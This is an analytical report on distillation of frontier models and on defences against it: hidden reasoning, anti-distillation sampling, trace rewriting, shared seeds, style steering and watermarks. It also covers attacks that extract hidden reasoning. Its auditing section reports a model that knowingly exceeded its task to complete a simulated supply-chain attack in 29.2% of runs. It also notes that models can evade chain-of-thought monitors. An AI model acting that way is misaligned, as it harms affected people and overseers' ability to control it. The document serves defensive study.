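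Account bans have become routine. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Strengthens AI Model Safeguards Against Unauthorised Attacks* reported in November 2026 that OpenAI's weekly enforcement now covers between thousands and tens of thousands of accounts. According to OKDiario's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos*, OpenAI attributes some of the distillation attempts to DeepSeek and to people linked to Moonshot. The steady volume suggests that bans make a campaign harder without ending it. Bans can also come too late, since at the peak rate Anthropic measured for Alibaba, nearly 3 million exchanges a day, a distiller would collect 5,000 answers in less than three minutes.

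A campaign that uses several developers' models may look small to each of them. The NSA, CISA and FBI describe companies that spread their requests over many providers and switch automatically when one blocks them. Anthropic and OpenAI therefore share technical indicators, such as signs of a fraudulent network, with other developers and the authorities. Sharing these can expose more than one distiller at a time, since some of the accounts that Anthropic linked to Alibaba also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. Security Management reports that the White House plans to give companies information about foreign campaigns and help them coordinate. According to Lawfare, the plan is unlikely to worry Chinese developers much.

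Sharing information about suspected distillers also spreads mistakes, so a customer whom one developer wrongly flags could lose access to several models at once and might never learn why. The agencies further recommend that developers subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers. If developers do this, an honest customer might not even notice being flagged.

Cooperation matters because distillers can choose the least protected teacher model. Zhipu wanted to distill the cyber skills of Anthropic's Fable model, which has stronger safeguards in that field. Anthropic says that Zhipu eventually gave up and switched to the older Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's leading model, because Zhipu's employees judged that those models had weaker safeguards.

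### Vetted access to sensitive capabilities

Developers can also withhold their most dangerous capabilities from the general public. Anthropic offers its Mythos models only to selected users and has seen no attempts to distill them. OpenAI announced a similar plan in December 2025. IT Magazine's *OpenAI verschärft Sicherheitskonzept für eigene KI-Modelle* describes a trusted access programme that gives security professionals different levels of permission for defensive work.

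Restricting a model to approved users is the most direct of the controls, because distillers cannot train on answers they never get. It also works against small-scale collection, which traffic analysis may miss. But it depends on the approved users being trustworthy and their accounts being secure, and Security Management reports that in April 2026 Anthropic was investigating claims that unauthorised people had reached Mythos. The absence of known attempts to distil such a model is only mildly reassuring, because most distillers cannot query it.

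Vetting delays some honest users and excludes others. A large bank's security team can probably get approval, but a volunteer who maintains widely used free software may find it harder to prove who he is and why he needs access. Both might use the model to find and repair the same kind of flaw.

Vetting also protects only the answers that the developer has classified as sensitive. The student models in the chemistry experiment improved at hazardous tasks after training on harmless answers alone. Anthropic reports that in its own research, distilled models became more useful for dangerous biological or cyber work even when the collected exchanges contained little about those subjects. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* warns that a student model trained on ordinary programming and defensive security answers may learn skills that help with attacks. To block this route by vetting,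 a developer would have to check everyone who wants help with chemistry homework or everyday programming.

### Small collections and purchased conversations

The reported campaigns were large because their operators apparently wanted broad improvements in commercial models. An adversary with a narrower aim needs much less data. In the chemistry experiment, about 1,000 harmless answers were enough for a significant gain, and one paying customer could collect them within a couple of months of ordinary use. The provider would see no linked accounts or unusual volume, and each question would look like one a chemistry student might ask.

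A developer could flag accounts on weaker evidence, but this would mostly flag chemists and students. Identity checks might deter someone who fears that investigators will trace him later. They would not stop a person with genuine documents and no record, because he has done nothing visibly wrong when he asks his questions.

Purchased conversations are even harder to control, because the buyer never contacts the developer. Anthropic says that SenseTime trained on exchanges that third-party vendors had gathered from people using Claude through other companies' applications and routing services. Those people were using Claude for their own purposes, so their traffic contained no sign of distillation. Anthropic also alleges that MiniMax used a shell company to set up a reseller offering only Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, apparently to collect customers' conversations.

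The developer can look for such intermediaries and close their accounts, and it can forbid the sale of conversations in its contracts. Closing a reseller's accounts cuts off all of its customers, most of whom may not know that anyone is recording them, and has no effect on conversations that have already been sold. If a legitimate application secretly sells copies of its logs, the developer may see only normal use by a paying customer.

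Someone who buys conversations cannot choose the questions, which is a drawback if the buyer has a narrow aim. The 2023 imitation experiments showed that a student model can learn less about one subject from a large mixed collection than from a few thousand well-chosen questions. A small set of purchased logs may therefore contain little of use, but a seller with tens of millions of conversations could well have several thousand on a common subject such as chemistry.

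## Withholding the model's reasoning

A developer that sells access to a model must provide answers but can choose how much of the model's reasoning to show. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google typically hide the full reasoning trace and show only a short summary with the final answer. They do this partly to hinder distillation. The Frontier Model Forum calls reasoning traces a prime target for distillation, and OpenAI says they can contain information that the final answer leaves out. Developers also hide traces because they may repeat a user's personal data or the developer's confidential instructions.

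### What a student loses

Suppose a customer asks an agent, a model that works through a task in many steps with software tools, to find out why a program crashes. The trace might contain an initial guess that the date format is at fault, a test result that rules this out, and then the observation that every crash involves an empty file. The summary might read, "I ruled out the date format and found that the program cannot handle empty files." The record of tool use shows which files the model opened and which tests it ran, and the final answer contains the corrected code.

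A student trained on the trace can learn when to drop an idea and what to look for next. Without the trace, the tool record still shows that the teacher ran a test on the dates, but not why. In Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Compaction Flaw Exposed AI Reasoning to Researchers*, the security firm Xint similarly argues that abandoned approaches and corrections make raw reasoning much richer training data than final answers.

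Students can still learn a lot without seeing the teacher's reasoning. Kopiczko, Blankevoort and Asano (2026), in *CoT-Proxy*, trained students on a teacher's actions alone, leaving the space for reasoning empty and penalizing the students for drifting too far from the original model. When allowed to reason again, the students reasoned in their own style but acted more like the teacher. The teacher was Qwen3.6-27B, a released model, and the test was AppWorld, in which a model completes everyday tasks in simulated apps. A student with 4 billion parameters improved from 7% to 18%, and one with 32 billion from 12% to 25%. Adding short summaries of the teacher's reasoning raised the smaller student to 35%, a larger gain than it had made from the actions alone.

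Kopiczko and colleagues then used a hosted teacher, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, and trained the same small student on its visible outputs and OpenAI's summaries of its reasoning, which any customer can get. The student's score rose from 7% to 48% on AppWorld and from 3% to 28% on a test of real software bugs. The researchers did not have Luna's full traces, so they could not measure how much the student missed by not training on them.

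### OpenAI's study of cyber skills

In November 2026, OpenAI published an internal comparison of students trained with and without a teacher's reasoning traces. The teacher, a model of the same class as OpenAI's flagship, GPT-6 Astra, worked on programming and defensive security tasks. Every training run started from the same pretrained student. In the baseline, the student learned from the final responses, reasoning summaries and tool interactions that users normally see. In the other condition, it had the teacher's exact traces. OpenAI fine-tuned the students, gave them a small amount of reinforcement learning and then tested their cyber skills.

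The scores below are percentages from OpenAI's chart, as reported by the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 in *OpenAI、AIの「推論」抜き取り対策を公表 攻撃の成功率は社内試験で54％から0.2％に* (2026). ExploitBench measures how far a model can exploit known flaws in browsers and similar software, and SEC-bench Pro is another cybersecurity test. The inference budget is how much text the student may write while working on a task, measured here by a weighted count of tokens.

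| Test and stage of training | Inference budget | Trained with summaries | Trained with exact traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench, after fine-tuning | About 520,000 | 13.9 | 20.3 |
| ExploitBench, after reinforcement learning | About 520,000 | 26.2 | 36.0 |
| ExploitBench, after reinforcement learning | About 16,000 | 18.0 | 13.6 |
| SEC-bench Pro, after fine-tuning | About 520,000 | 1.5 | 13.3 |
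| SEC-bench Pro, after reinforcement learning | About 520,000 | 30.6 | 38.4 |

After fine-tuning, the student trained on exact traces usually did better. OKDiario reports that after reinforcement learning it led only at the largest inference budget OpenAI tested, and that the student trained on summaries did better at smaller budgets. Asianet Newsable reports less precisely that the advantage persisted at "higher inference budgets", so it is not quite clear at what budget exact traces start to beat summaries. The reversal may occur because a student trained on full traces learns to reason at length and uses up a small budget before it finishes.

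The advantage appears only at the largest budget, the one a determined attacker would choose. At $20 per million tokens, 520,000 tokens cost about $10, very little for someone with a valuable target. At that budget, the student with summaries reached 73% of the other student's score on ExploitBench and 80% on SEC-bench Pro.

Reinforcement learning made a bigger difference than the traces did. The student trained on summaries scored 26.2% and 30.6% on the two tests with reinforcement learning, while the student trained on exact traces scored only 20.3% and 13.3% without it. A distiller who can't get the traces can therefore make up for much of their absence with further training. Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026) argue in *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* that approximate traces may then be enough. A distiller who has the exact traces can also use reinforcement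 learning, and would still do better at the largest budget.

OpenAI concludes that protecting its models' reasoning can limit how much cyber capability passes to a student. The results support this for a student with a large budget, but they come from one student model and one training procedure, and OpenAI plans to try others. OpenAI also has a commercial interest in hiding the reasoning traces. 日本時事新聞 gives no score for the student before training or for one that received only reinforcement learning, so its figures do not show how much of either student's performance came from the teacher. The comparison also did not include a student trained only on final answers, so it can't show how much more protection OpenAI would get by withholding the summaries as well.

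### How well the reasoning stays hidden

Withholding a model's reasoning helps only if outsiders can't extract it. In 2026, outside researchers extracted hidden reasoning from models by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and the companies blocked the reported methods, according to The Indian Express' *Can an AI model’s ‘reasoning’ be extracted?* and Infosecurity Magazine.

OpenAI has since strengthened its protections. It trains its models to recognise and refuse attempts at extraction, and separate filters check both requests and outputs. To test these measures, OpenAI had six other models attack its own. The attacking models could adapt to the responses they received, but had only the information available to an outside user. They recovered reasoning from an earlier request in an average of 54.0% of attempts against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards, released in September, and 0.2% against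 GPT-6.2 Astra with updated safeguards, released on 17 November. For reasoning from the current request, the success rate fell from 22.9% to 0.9%.

OpenAI ran these tests itself, and none of the press accounts mentions an outside check. The model and its safeguards both changed between the two measurements, so the figures do not show how much each contributed. An average over six attackers can also hide one that does much better than the others, and a real adversary would use the best method they could find.

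An adversary would also choose the easier target, which was reasoning from earlier requests in September (54.0% success) and reasoning from the current request in November (0.9%). By this measure, the improvement is 60-fold, not the 270-fold implied by the fall from 54.0% to 0.2%. If every attempt had the average chance of success, an adversary would have needed about 1,850 attempts in September, and would need about 111,000 in November, to collect 1,000 traces, the number that Muennighoff and colleagues used for their mathematics student. The July campaign against OpenAI made 16,000 requests in two days, so 111,000 is feasible. But more than 99% of attempts would fail, and each failure would give the developer another chance to notice the adversary and close their accounts.

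Anthropic announced similar measures on 12 October. According to 日本時事新聞, the company reported that reasoning extraction on its own platform had fallen to between a tenth and less than a hundredth of the earlier level. Anthropic also reported that it wrongly blocks fewer than 0.1% of legitimate requests. OpenAI's document has no such figure, which is an important omission because a filter can reach a very low extraction rate by blocking many legitimate requests for an explanation.

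### What users and auditors give up

Some of the burden falls on companies that build products on these models. With GPT-6.2, if an application changes an earlier part of a conversation, OpenAI's system discards the reasoning that came after it. Many applications do this for ordinary reasons, such as shortening a long conversation or a tool's output. The model then has to redo the reasoning, which takes longer, costs more and sometimes makes the answer worse. OpenAI advises developers to add to the history without rewriting it, and offers a tool that shortens conversations while keeping the later reasoning. Anthropic also asked some developers to change their applications, and it charges for requests that its filters block.

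Users also lose a way of checking what an agent is doing. O'Shei (2026), in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*, objects that customers pay for the reasoning tokens and need them to work out what happened in complex tasks. He concedes that a trace isn't always reliable, but points out that it often gives the first sign that an agent has gone wrong. An agent that is about to delete the wrong database may write down its plan several steps earlier. A user who reads that plan can stop the deletion, which the tool record might show only after the data are gone. A summary would help only if it mentioned the plan and arrived in time.

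Withholding reasoning creates a similar problem for outside auditors. The UK government's AI Security Institute tested whether GPT-6 Astra would attack systems outside its assigned task, in a simulation with no real targets. Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’* reports that Astra completed a simulated supply-chain attack, which means planting malicious code in software that others rely on, in 29.2% of runs. Its reasoning showed that it had often recognised the limits of the task before going beyond them. Its actions alone would not have shown this. Auditors need to know whether a model misunderstood its instructions or disregarded them, because the two problems require different remedies.

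Hiding reasoning traces from customers doesn't stop the developer from reading them. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* describes monitoring the traces as one of several layers of protection, alongside safety training, behavioural tests and reviews of the code that agents write. OpenAI has also committed not to train directly on what the traces say, because a model under such pressure might learn to write harmless-looking reasoning. The same concern is an argument for hiding the traces. If customers read every trace, the company would have a strong reason to make the traces polite and presentable, which might make them less informative for everyone.

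Developers can also argue that users lose less than they think, because reasoning is becoming a less reliable guide to what a model will do. OpenAI tested 13 models on instructions about their own reasoning, such as avoiding certain words or writing only in lowercase, and none followed them more than 15.4% of the time. GPT-6 Astra later followed such instructions in 60.9% of cases on medium-length traces, compared with 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Some of Astra's successful simulated attacks contained no reasoning, only tool calls, which customers can still see when reasoning is withheld.

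The same findings weaken OpenAI's case for relying on its own monitoring. OpenAI acknowledges that models of Astra's class could evade its monitors under adversarial conditions, although most of the evidence comes from tests in which researchers told the model to do so. If OpenAI's monitors can miss things, it would help to have more people checking for different problems. OpenAI looks for behaviour that is unsafe or contrary to what the user wanted, but it knows less than the customer about which database matters or which supplier the agent should never pay.

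The objection is strong for auditors, but developers can meet it by letting a few vetted institutions read full traces under contract. This would give distillers little opportunity to collect the traces, and the British tests suggest that such access is workable. Ordinary customers are harder to help, because a distiller can pose as one of them. Customers could define their own warning signs, and the developer could check the full trace for them on its servers and return only an alert. A distiller would learn very little from the alerts, but customers would have to trust the developer to run the check properly.

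## Altering outputs so that they teach a student less

Hiding a model's reasoning withholds it from every customer. Several research groups have instead looked for ways to keep showing the reasoning while making it less useful as training data, an approach they call anti-distillation. They have mostly tested their methods on mathematics, where a final answer can stay correct even if the steps before it change.

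### Antidistillation sampling

The best-known method is antidistillation sampling, which Savani and colleagues proposed in 2025. It makes the teacher more likely to sample tokens that are still plausible but would make a student trained on them worse.

A token may harm one student but not another, and the developer does not know which model a distiller will use. The developer therefore picks a small model that it can run itself as a stand-in, along with a set of problems on which it wants students to do badly. Let φ be the stand-in's weights and ℓ its loss on those problems, which rises as its answers get worse.

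The obvious way to test a token would be to train the stand-in on it for one step and then measure ℓ again. But a vocabulary has many thousands of tokens, and the developer would have to repeat the test for each of them at every position. Savani and colleagues found a shortcut. Let g be the gradient of ℓ, the direction in which a small change to the weights raises ℓ fastest. A small training step on token w changes ℓ in proportion to

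$$g \cdot \nabla_\phi \log q_\phi(w)$$

where q_φ(w) is the probability that the stand-in gives to w. The same product also measures how fast the log-probability of w rises when the stand-in's weights move along g. So the developer can make one slightly worse copy of the stand-in, with weights φ + εg for a small ε, and compare the two models' probabilities:

$$\hat\Delta(w) = \frac{\log q_{\phi+\epsilon g}(w) - \log q_\phi(w)}{\epsilon}$$

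If the worse copy gives a token a higher probability than the original does, training on that token would push the stand-in towards the worse copy. The teacher then draws its next token with probability

$$P(w) = \frac{1}{Z}\exp\Big(\frac{\log p(w)}{T} + \lambda\,\hat\Delta(w)\Big)$$

Here p(w) is the teacher's own probability for the token, T is the temperature, and Z makes the results add up to one. The developer sets the strength with λ, and setting it to zero gives ordinary sampling.

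In the earlier three-word example, the teacher gave the words probabilities of 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. Suppose their values of Δ̂ are −1, 2 and 0, so that training on the second word would harm a student. At temperature 1 and a λ of 0.1, the probabilities become about 0.61, 0.30 and 0.09. At a λ of 0.5 they become 0.35, 0.57 and 0.08, so the teacher writes the second word more often than the first, which it originally ranked highest.

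Savani and colleagues used a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 as the teacher, Qwen2.5-3B as the stand-in for the student and Llama 3.2 3B as the real student. The method worked even though the stand-in and the student came from different model families. The teacher still solved 70% of the mathematics problems, while the student ended up less accurate than before distillation. Raising the temperature, which makes the teacher's text more random, harmed the student as much only once the teacher's accuracy had fallen to 20%.

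The teacher's reasoning gets worse before its answers do. At a setting where the teacher's accuracy was 70.8%, its reasoning about a painter's sales began by repeating the word "fiber" several times and apologizing for being unable to help, then gave a correct solution. At a stronger setting, where accuracy was 28.4%, much of the reasoning was gibberish in several languages. A customer who wanted to check the teacher's work would not accept the reasoning at either setting.

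### Rewriting the reasoning

Ma, Yeoh and colleagues (2026), in *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting*, let the teacher write normally and have a second model rewrite its reasoning before the customer sees it. They used another language model to propose instructions for the second model over five rounds. To score each instruction, they trained three small stand-in students on reasoning rewritten with it and measured how far the students' accuracy fell on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. The best-scoring instruction was to use dense and obscure technical language.

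The teacher was the same 7-billion-parameter model that Savani and colleagues had used. Llama 3.2 3B solved 57.7% of the GSM8K problems after training on the teacher's original reasoning and 8.6% after training on the rewritten reasoning. For Qwen2.5 1.5B, accuracy fell from 74.9% to 13.6%. The teacher's accuracy rose from 88.8% to 91.6%, because the rewriting model, gpt-oss-120b, is much larger and corrected some of the teacher's mistakes.

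A developer that wants to protect its best model has no better model to do the rewriting. Ma and colleagues also tested this case, using gpt-oss-120b as both teacher and rewriter. The teacher's accuracy fell only from 93.5% to 93.3%, while the Llama student's fell from 54.5% to 19.9%. When the 7-billion-parameter teacher rewrote its own reasoning, the student still reached 30.2%. The method therefore needs a capable rewriter, and running one on every answer adds cost and delay.

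For these students, rewriting the reasoning was about as effective as hiding it. Students trained on the final answers alone scored 5.2% (Llama) and 6.1% (Qwen) on GSM8K, about as low as those trained on rewritten reasoning. Unlike hiding the reasoning, rewriting it still gives customers something to read. A language model graded the rewritten text 3.73 out of 5 for readability, compared with 3.96 for the original and 2.66 for antidistillation sampling. But the winning instruction explicitly calls for obscuring the reasoning for non-specialists, so a language model's grade is a poor guide to how readable an ordinary customer would find it.

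The obscure vocabulary does not fully explain the effect. When Ma and colleagues told the teacher to write in this style from the start, students stayed within 3% of their normal accuracy, so the rewriting must change something else that affects how well a student learns.

### Giving accounts the same random numbers

A language model's choice of tokens depends on random numbers, which a program generates from a starting value called a seed. Given the same question and seed, the teacher writes the same answer. *Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* (Diao, Gai and colleagues, 2026) leaves the teacher unchanged and controls only the seed.

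The service sorts questions by meaning into secret groups and counts how many questions each account has asked in each group. The group and the count determine the seed. If two accounts each ask their third question about fractions, they get the same seed, so similar questions will tend to get similar answers. If one of them then asks a fourth question about fractions, it gets a new seed.

"Lossless" means that a single account gets the same service as it would without the defence. Every possible answer keeps its original probability, and the answers to one account remain independent. The guarantee does not cover people who use several accounts. A research group that runs a large evaluation through many accounts would get less varied answers, and Diao and colleagues recommend giving such groups separate access.

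When accounts share seeds, a distiller with many accounts gets more repetition and less new information. In the simplest version, each of K accounts draws T answers without asking questions. Diao and colleagues derive a limit on how much worse a student can do on new data than on its training data. With independent answers, this limit is proportional to 1/√(KT). With shared seeds, every account receives the same T answers, so the limit is proportional to 1/√T, which is ten times as large for a distiller with 100 accounts. For real questions, the theory predicts a strong effect only if the questions fall into far fewer groups than the distiller has accounts.

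In the language experiments, the teacher was a large Qwen model and the training set contained ten versions of each question. Versions in the same group shared a seed 70% of the time, to imitate imperfect sorting. Llama 3.1 8B started at 43.6% on GSM8K and reached 73.4% with independent answers and 62.7% with shared seeds. Across five comparisons in mathematics and programming, students kept 56% to 81% of their normal gain.

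That effect is modest, probably because each student still had independent answers to thousands of different questions. The sharing also has to be nearly complete. In an experiment with one million generated images and 50 accounts, complete sharing raised a student's error score from 8.5 to 29.8. When the accounts shared 70% of the randomness and the sorting was 70% accurate, the score rose only to 9.2.

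The defence also has no effect on someone who uses one account, because it guarantees normal service to that account. One account is enough to collect a dataset as small as the one in the chemistry experiment.

### Changing the style for suspected distillers

Lippmann and Yang found that much of what students gain from reasoning traces comes from the traces' style. In *Antidistillation is Cheap*, Ngo and Chattopadhyay (2026) based a defence on this finding by degrading that style. They recorded the teacher's internal activity while it processed 200 ordinary answers and 200 answers in an unhelpful style, then calculated the average difference between the two sets. Adding this difference to the teacher's internal activity as it generates text pushes its output towards the unhelpful style without any written instruction.

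When a detector flags a user as a distiller, the service answers each of that user's requests in one of four styles, picked at random: informal thinking aloud, an irrelevant digression before the solution, a wrong attempt followed by a correct one, or heavy jargon. Everyone else gets normal answers. The method needs no stand-in student and adds little delay. The teacher, Gemma 3 12B, took 200 seconds to answer 20 problems normally, 236 seconds with the altered style and 719 seconds with antidistillation sampling. About 1% of the restyled answers had no final answer, compared with 19% under antidistillation sampling.

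The protection is weaker than with rewriting. Across four students and two mathematics tests, accuracy fell by about 6% to 12%. The effect was much smaller on multiple-choice questions. The digressions alone did more damage, cutting one student's accuracy on GSM8K by up to 32%. The teacher was also more accurate on GSM8K in that style than in the other three. However, Ngo and Chattopadhyay report that a capable language model can clean up the altered answers enough to make them good training data again.

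The method needs a reliable detector of distillation requests, but the experiments did not include one. Students trained on data with half the answers altered did about as well as students trained on normal answers, and the damage became pronounced only when 75% were altered. A detector therefore has to catch most of a distiller's requests. It will also flag some honest users, who would get digressions and false starts without knowing why. Stronger settings can change the final answer. In one example, the teacher rounded a fraction early and gave a babysitter's pay as $9.96 instead of $10.

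The four methods compare as follows.

| Method | Stand-in student | Honest users affected | Reported effect on students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antidistillation sampling (Savani and colleagues) | Yes | Everyone | Below starting accuracy, with the teacher at 70% |
| Rewriting (Ma and colleagues) | Yes, to choose the instruction | Everyone who reads the reasoning | From 57.7% to 8.6% for a Llama student |
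| Shared seeds (Diao and colleagues) | No | Those with several accounts | 56% to 81% of the normal gain remains |
| Altered style (Ngo and Chattopadhyay) | No | Those wrongly flagged | Accuracy 6% to 12% lower |

None of the methods requires the developer to know the distiller's student. But if a method relies on stand-in students, its effect may not carry over to a very different student, a risk that Ma and colleagues acknowledge.

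### Reinforcement learning after distillation

These studies measured students immediately after fine-tuning on the teacher's text. Javaheri and colleagues object that a serious distiller would keep training the student. AI companies commonly follow such fine-tuning with reinforcement learning, and a defence that looks effective before that stage may make no difference by the end of it.

The first experiment tested whether a distiller would gain from combining distillation with reinforcement learning. Llama 3.2 3B averaged 2.2% on three mathematics tests before training, 19.8% after distillation alone, 24.3% after reinforcement learning alone and 30.5% after both. Smaller Qwen models and a Gemma model also did best with both, though the extra gain was small for the Qwen models. Distillation increased the number of problems that a student could solve at least once in many attempts, and reinforcement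 learning made it solve them more reliably.

They then tested antidistillation sampling at several strengths, describing each by how much accuracy the teacher loses. The table shows the students' average percentage scores on the three mathematics tests before and after reinforcement learning (RL).

| Student's training text | Qwen 0.5B, before RL | Qwen 0.5B, after RL | Llama 3B, before RL | Llama 3B, after RL |
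|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.3 | 40.3 | 12.1 | 24.3 |
| Unaltered | 38.0 | 40.6 | 18.5 | 27.9 |
| Altered, teacher loses 10% | 34.9 | 40.8 | 17.1 | 22.3 |
| Altered, teacher loses 30% | 30.7 | 41.3 | 14.0 | 21.4 |
| Altered, teacher loses 86% | 13.1 | 34.3 | Not tested | Not tested |

The Qwen results are weak evidence on whether altered text can still pass on a teacher's skill. The two milder settings lowered the student's score by 3 and 7 points before reinforcement learning, and these gaps had disappeared afterwards, which seems to support the objection. But the student reached 40.3% by reinforcement learning without any teacher, and unaltered distillation added only 0.3 points to that, so the defence had almost no benefit to remove.

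In the Llama experiment, distillation did have a lasting benefit, and the defence removed it. At the mildest setting, the gap between students trained on altered and unaltered text grew from 1.4 points to 5.6 after reinforcement learning. The student trained on altered text also ended up 2 points below one that was not trained on the teacher's text at all. Javaheri and colleagues suggest that the altered answers may simply have been equivalent to those of a worse teacher. They add that still milder settings, which reduced the teacher's accuracy less, had no effect on the student, and they consider even a 10% loss of accuracy too large for a commercial model. That is a good reason not to use antidistillation sampling, but it does not show that reinforcement learning undoes the defence.

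Their stronger evidence concerns reasoning summaries. They trained some Llama 3.2 3B students on full traces and others on approximate reasoning reconstructed from summaries and answers. The hosted teachers were Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5 mini and Gemini Flash 3.6, though no full Gemini traces were available for comparison. With a released Qwen model as the teacher, the students trained on full traces did better at first on the two harder mathematics tests, but reinforcement learning left essentially no gap. With Claude and GPT-5 mini as teachers, the two kinds of student also performed similarly after reinforcement learning. Reconstructions made without the summaries gave no lasting benefit on hard problems, so the useful information came from the summaries.

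This seems to conflict with OpenAI's cyber study, in which exact traces kept an advantage after reinforcement learning when the student had a large inference budget. But OpenAI's student trained on the summaries themselves, not on fuller text reconstructed from them, and the tests were much harder. In the Qwen experiment, Javaheri and colleagues saw a small gap reappear after a second round of distillation and reinforcement learning, so full traces may matter more as students get better.

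The experiments with both stages of training used only mathematics and students of at most 3 billion parameters. They did not cover trace rewriting, shared seeds or altered styles, and Ma and colleagues tested only ordinary fine-tuning. The title, *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*, is therefore broader than the paper's evidence. But the basic criticism is sound, and anyone who proposes a new defence should test it after reinforcement learning and compare the result with reinforcement learning alone.

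The criticism also matters less in fields where the student's attempts are hard to score. A program can check a sum, run a piece of code or test whether an attack on a practice system worked, but it cannot easily check a chemical procedure, as the grading problems in the chemistry experiment showed. A distiller who wants a chemistry assistant would find it harder to repair a badly taught student this way.

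### Can text help a person without helping a student?

Javaheri and colleagues also argue more generally against altering answers one at a time. If the text a customer sees contains the same information as the full reasoning, a distiller can recover something close to that reasoning. If it contains less, honest customers lose the missing information too. They give the example of a researcher who asks for the steps of a proof. A distiller training a student to prove theorems asks for the same thing, so leaving out steps harms both.

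The rewriting experiment shows that text can be useful to a reader and still be poor training data. The final answers stayed correct and a language model rated the text readable, but students learned almost nothing from it. However, a distiller can process the text before training on it, and Ngo and Chattopadhyay found that this was effective against their own defence. Ma and colleagues tried a small paraphrasing model, which made their students even worse, but they did not try a large one. If the rewritten reasoning still contains all the original steps, a large model could probably make it usable again.

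The argument also assumes that the customer needs everything the student needs, which is not always true. Someone who wants the answer to a calculation may not care about the steps, so a developer can obscure or withhold them with little harm to that customer. But someone who asks how a type of reaction works needs the explanation itself, and the chemistry experiment collected answers of that kind. Obscure language or a deliberate false start would make those answers less useful to the customer, while clear answers would remain useful to a student. Nobody has tested any of the four methods on such answers.

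Javaheri and colleagues make an exception for individual fields. They consider the loss of usefulness from Anthropic's blocking of cybersecurity requests to its Fable model reasonable given the danger. Harmless answers from neighbouring fields would still get through.

The argument is weakest when a distiller collects many similar answers. An answer is just as useful to a customer if someone else has received a similar one, but a student model learns less from the second similar answer than from the first. A developer can exploit this difference only by looking at more than one answer at a time.

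### Defences that act on many answers at once

Javaheri and colleagues therefore recommend what they call batch-level defences, which respond to a set of related requests instead of a single one. Such defences could even catch a distiller who uses the teacher only to grade a student's attempts, which changing the style of the teacher's text would do little to stop.

They do not build or test one. They conclude from the public reports that developers' existing checks across requests probably detect campaigns only afterwards. To stop a campaign while it is running, a developer would have to work out quickly which accounts' requests belong together.

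The shared seeds of Diao and colleagues come closest to a working example. They take effect immediately and do not require the developer to decide who is a distiller, so nobody is falsely accused. The service only needs to store a count for each account and group of questions. However, the effect is weak, and Diao and colleagues concede that a distiller who worked out how the service groups questions could weaken it further.

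A defence that identifies distillers could respond more forcefully, for example by refusing further requests or altering the answers. It would then have all the problems of account monitoring, including false alarms. Linking requests across accounts also means comparing the conversations of unconnected people, which many business customers would dislike.

How much data a distiller needs limits all of these defences. Suppose a detector recognises a collection of 5,000 chemistry answers after the first 1,250, and the developer alters the rest. The altered share is then 75%, the level at which Ngo and Chattopadhyay saw clear damage in mathematics. But the distiller still has 1,250 unaltered answers, and Kaunismaa and colleagues reported a significant gain from about 1,000. To prevent that gain, the detector would have to recognise the collection within the first few hundred questions.

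## Marks in outputs that reveal a student trained on them

A developer that cannot stop a distiller may still be able to use an output watermark to show later that a particular student learned from its model. An output watermark is a statistical pattern in generated text that readers do not notice but that anyone with the secret key can test for. A student trained on marked text can pick up a faint version of the pattern. Developers introduced these watermarks mainly to identify AI-written text. Pan, Liu and colleagues (2025) report in *Can LLM Watermarks Robustly Prevent Unauthorized Knowledge Distillation?* that Google uses one in its Gemini chatbots. Anthropic adopted one for Claude as an EU duty to mark AI-generated content took effect in August 2026.

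### Green lists

In the simplest scheme, a program combines the last few tokens, called the window, with the secret key to select part of the vocabulary, the "green list". It then adds a fixed bonus to the model's score for every green token. In the earlier three-word example, the probabilities were 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. If only the second word is green and the bonus is 1, the first two words each get a probability of about 0.47. The green list changes with the window, so a reader without the key has trouble seeing any pattern.

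To test a text, the developer recomputes the green list at each position and counts the green tokens. With γ for the share of the vocabulary on the list, T for the number of tokens and G for the number of green ones, the test statistic is

$$z = \frac{G - \gamma T}{\sqrt{\gamma(1-\gamma)T}}$$

The z-score measures how many standard deviations the number of green tokens is above chance. If half of all tokens are green and a 1,000-token text contains 560 green ones, z is (560 − 500)/√250, or about 3.8. Fewer than one in 10,000 unmarked texts would score that high.

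A student's mark is usually much fainter, so testing a student takes far more text than testing a single document. If 51% of the student's words are green, 1,000 words give a z-score of only 0.6, but 100,000 words give 6.3.

### How a student picks up the mark

*Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* (Sander, Fernandez and colleagues, 2024) showed that ordinary fine-tuning on a language model's watermarked text leaves a detectable trace, which the paper calls radioactivity. If the teacher favoured green tokens after a certain window, the student learns to favour them there too. The green lists of different windows are unrelated, so the student learns nothing about windows missing from its training data. A good test therefore concentrates on windows common in the teacher's text.

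The teacher in their main experiment, Llama 2 7B, wrote 100,000 instructions with answers. The researchers trained Llama 1 7B on mixtures of marked and unmarked examples and measured the p-value, the probability of so strong a result from a student that had never seen marked text. How much marked data they needed depended on what the tester had:

| What the tester has | With a record of the distiller's data | Without such a record |
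|---|---|---|
| The student's weights | 1% marked, p below 10⁻³⁰ | 5% marked, p below 10⁻⁵ |
| Only the student's answers | 1% marked, p below 10⁻¹⁰ | About 10% marked, p below 10⁻⁵ |

A tester who has the student's weights can run marked text through it and check which token it predicts at every position. When the tester had only the student's answers, the test took roughly 10,000 queries. A developer is unlikely to have a record of the data if the distiller used unlinked accounts or bought conversations, so the most realistic case for a hosted student is the bottom-right one, where the tester has neither the weights nor a record of the data.

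Careless testing can produce false accusations. The tester prompts the student with marked text, and the student may repeat phrases from the prompt. When Sander and colleagues counted those repetitions, a student that had never trained on marked text got an average p-value below 10⁻³⁰. Excluding them raised the average to 0.42, close to the 0.5 expected of a sound test. *WoE Wrote It?* (2026) also found a false-alarm rate slightly above its 1% target and recommends testing unmarked control students alongside the suspect.

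### Marks that leave the probabilities unchanged

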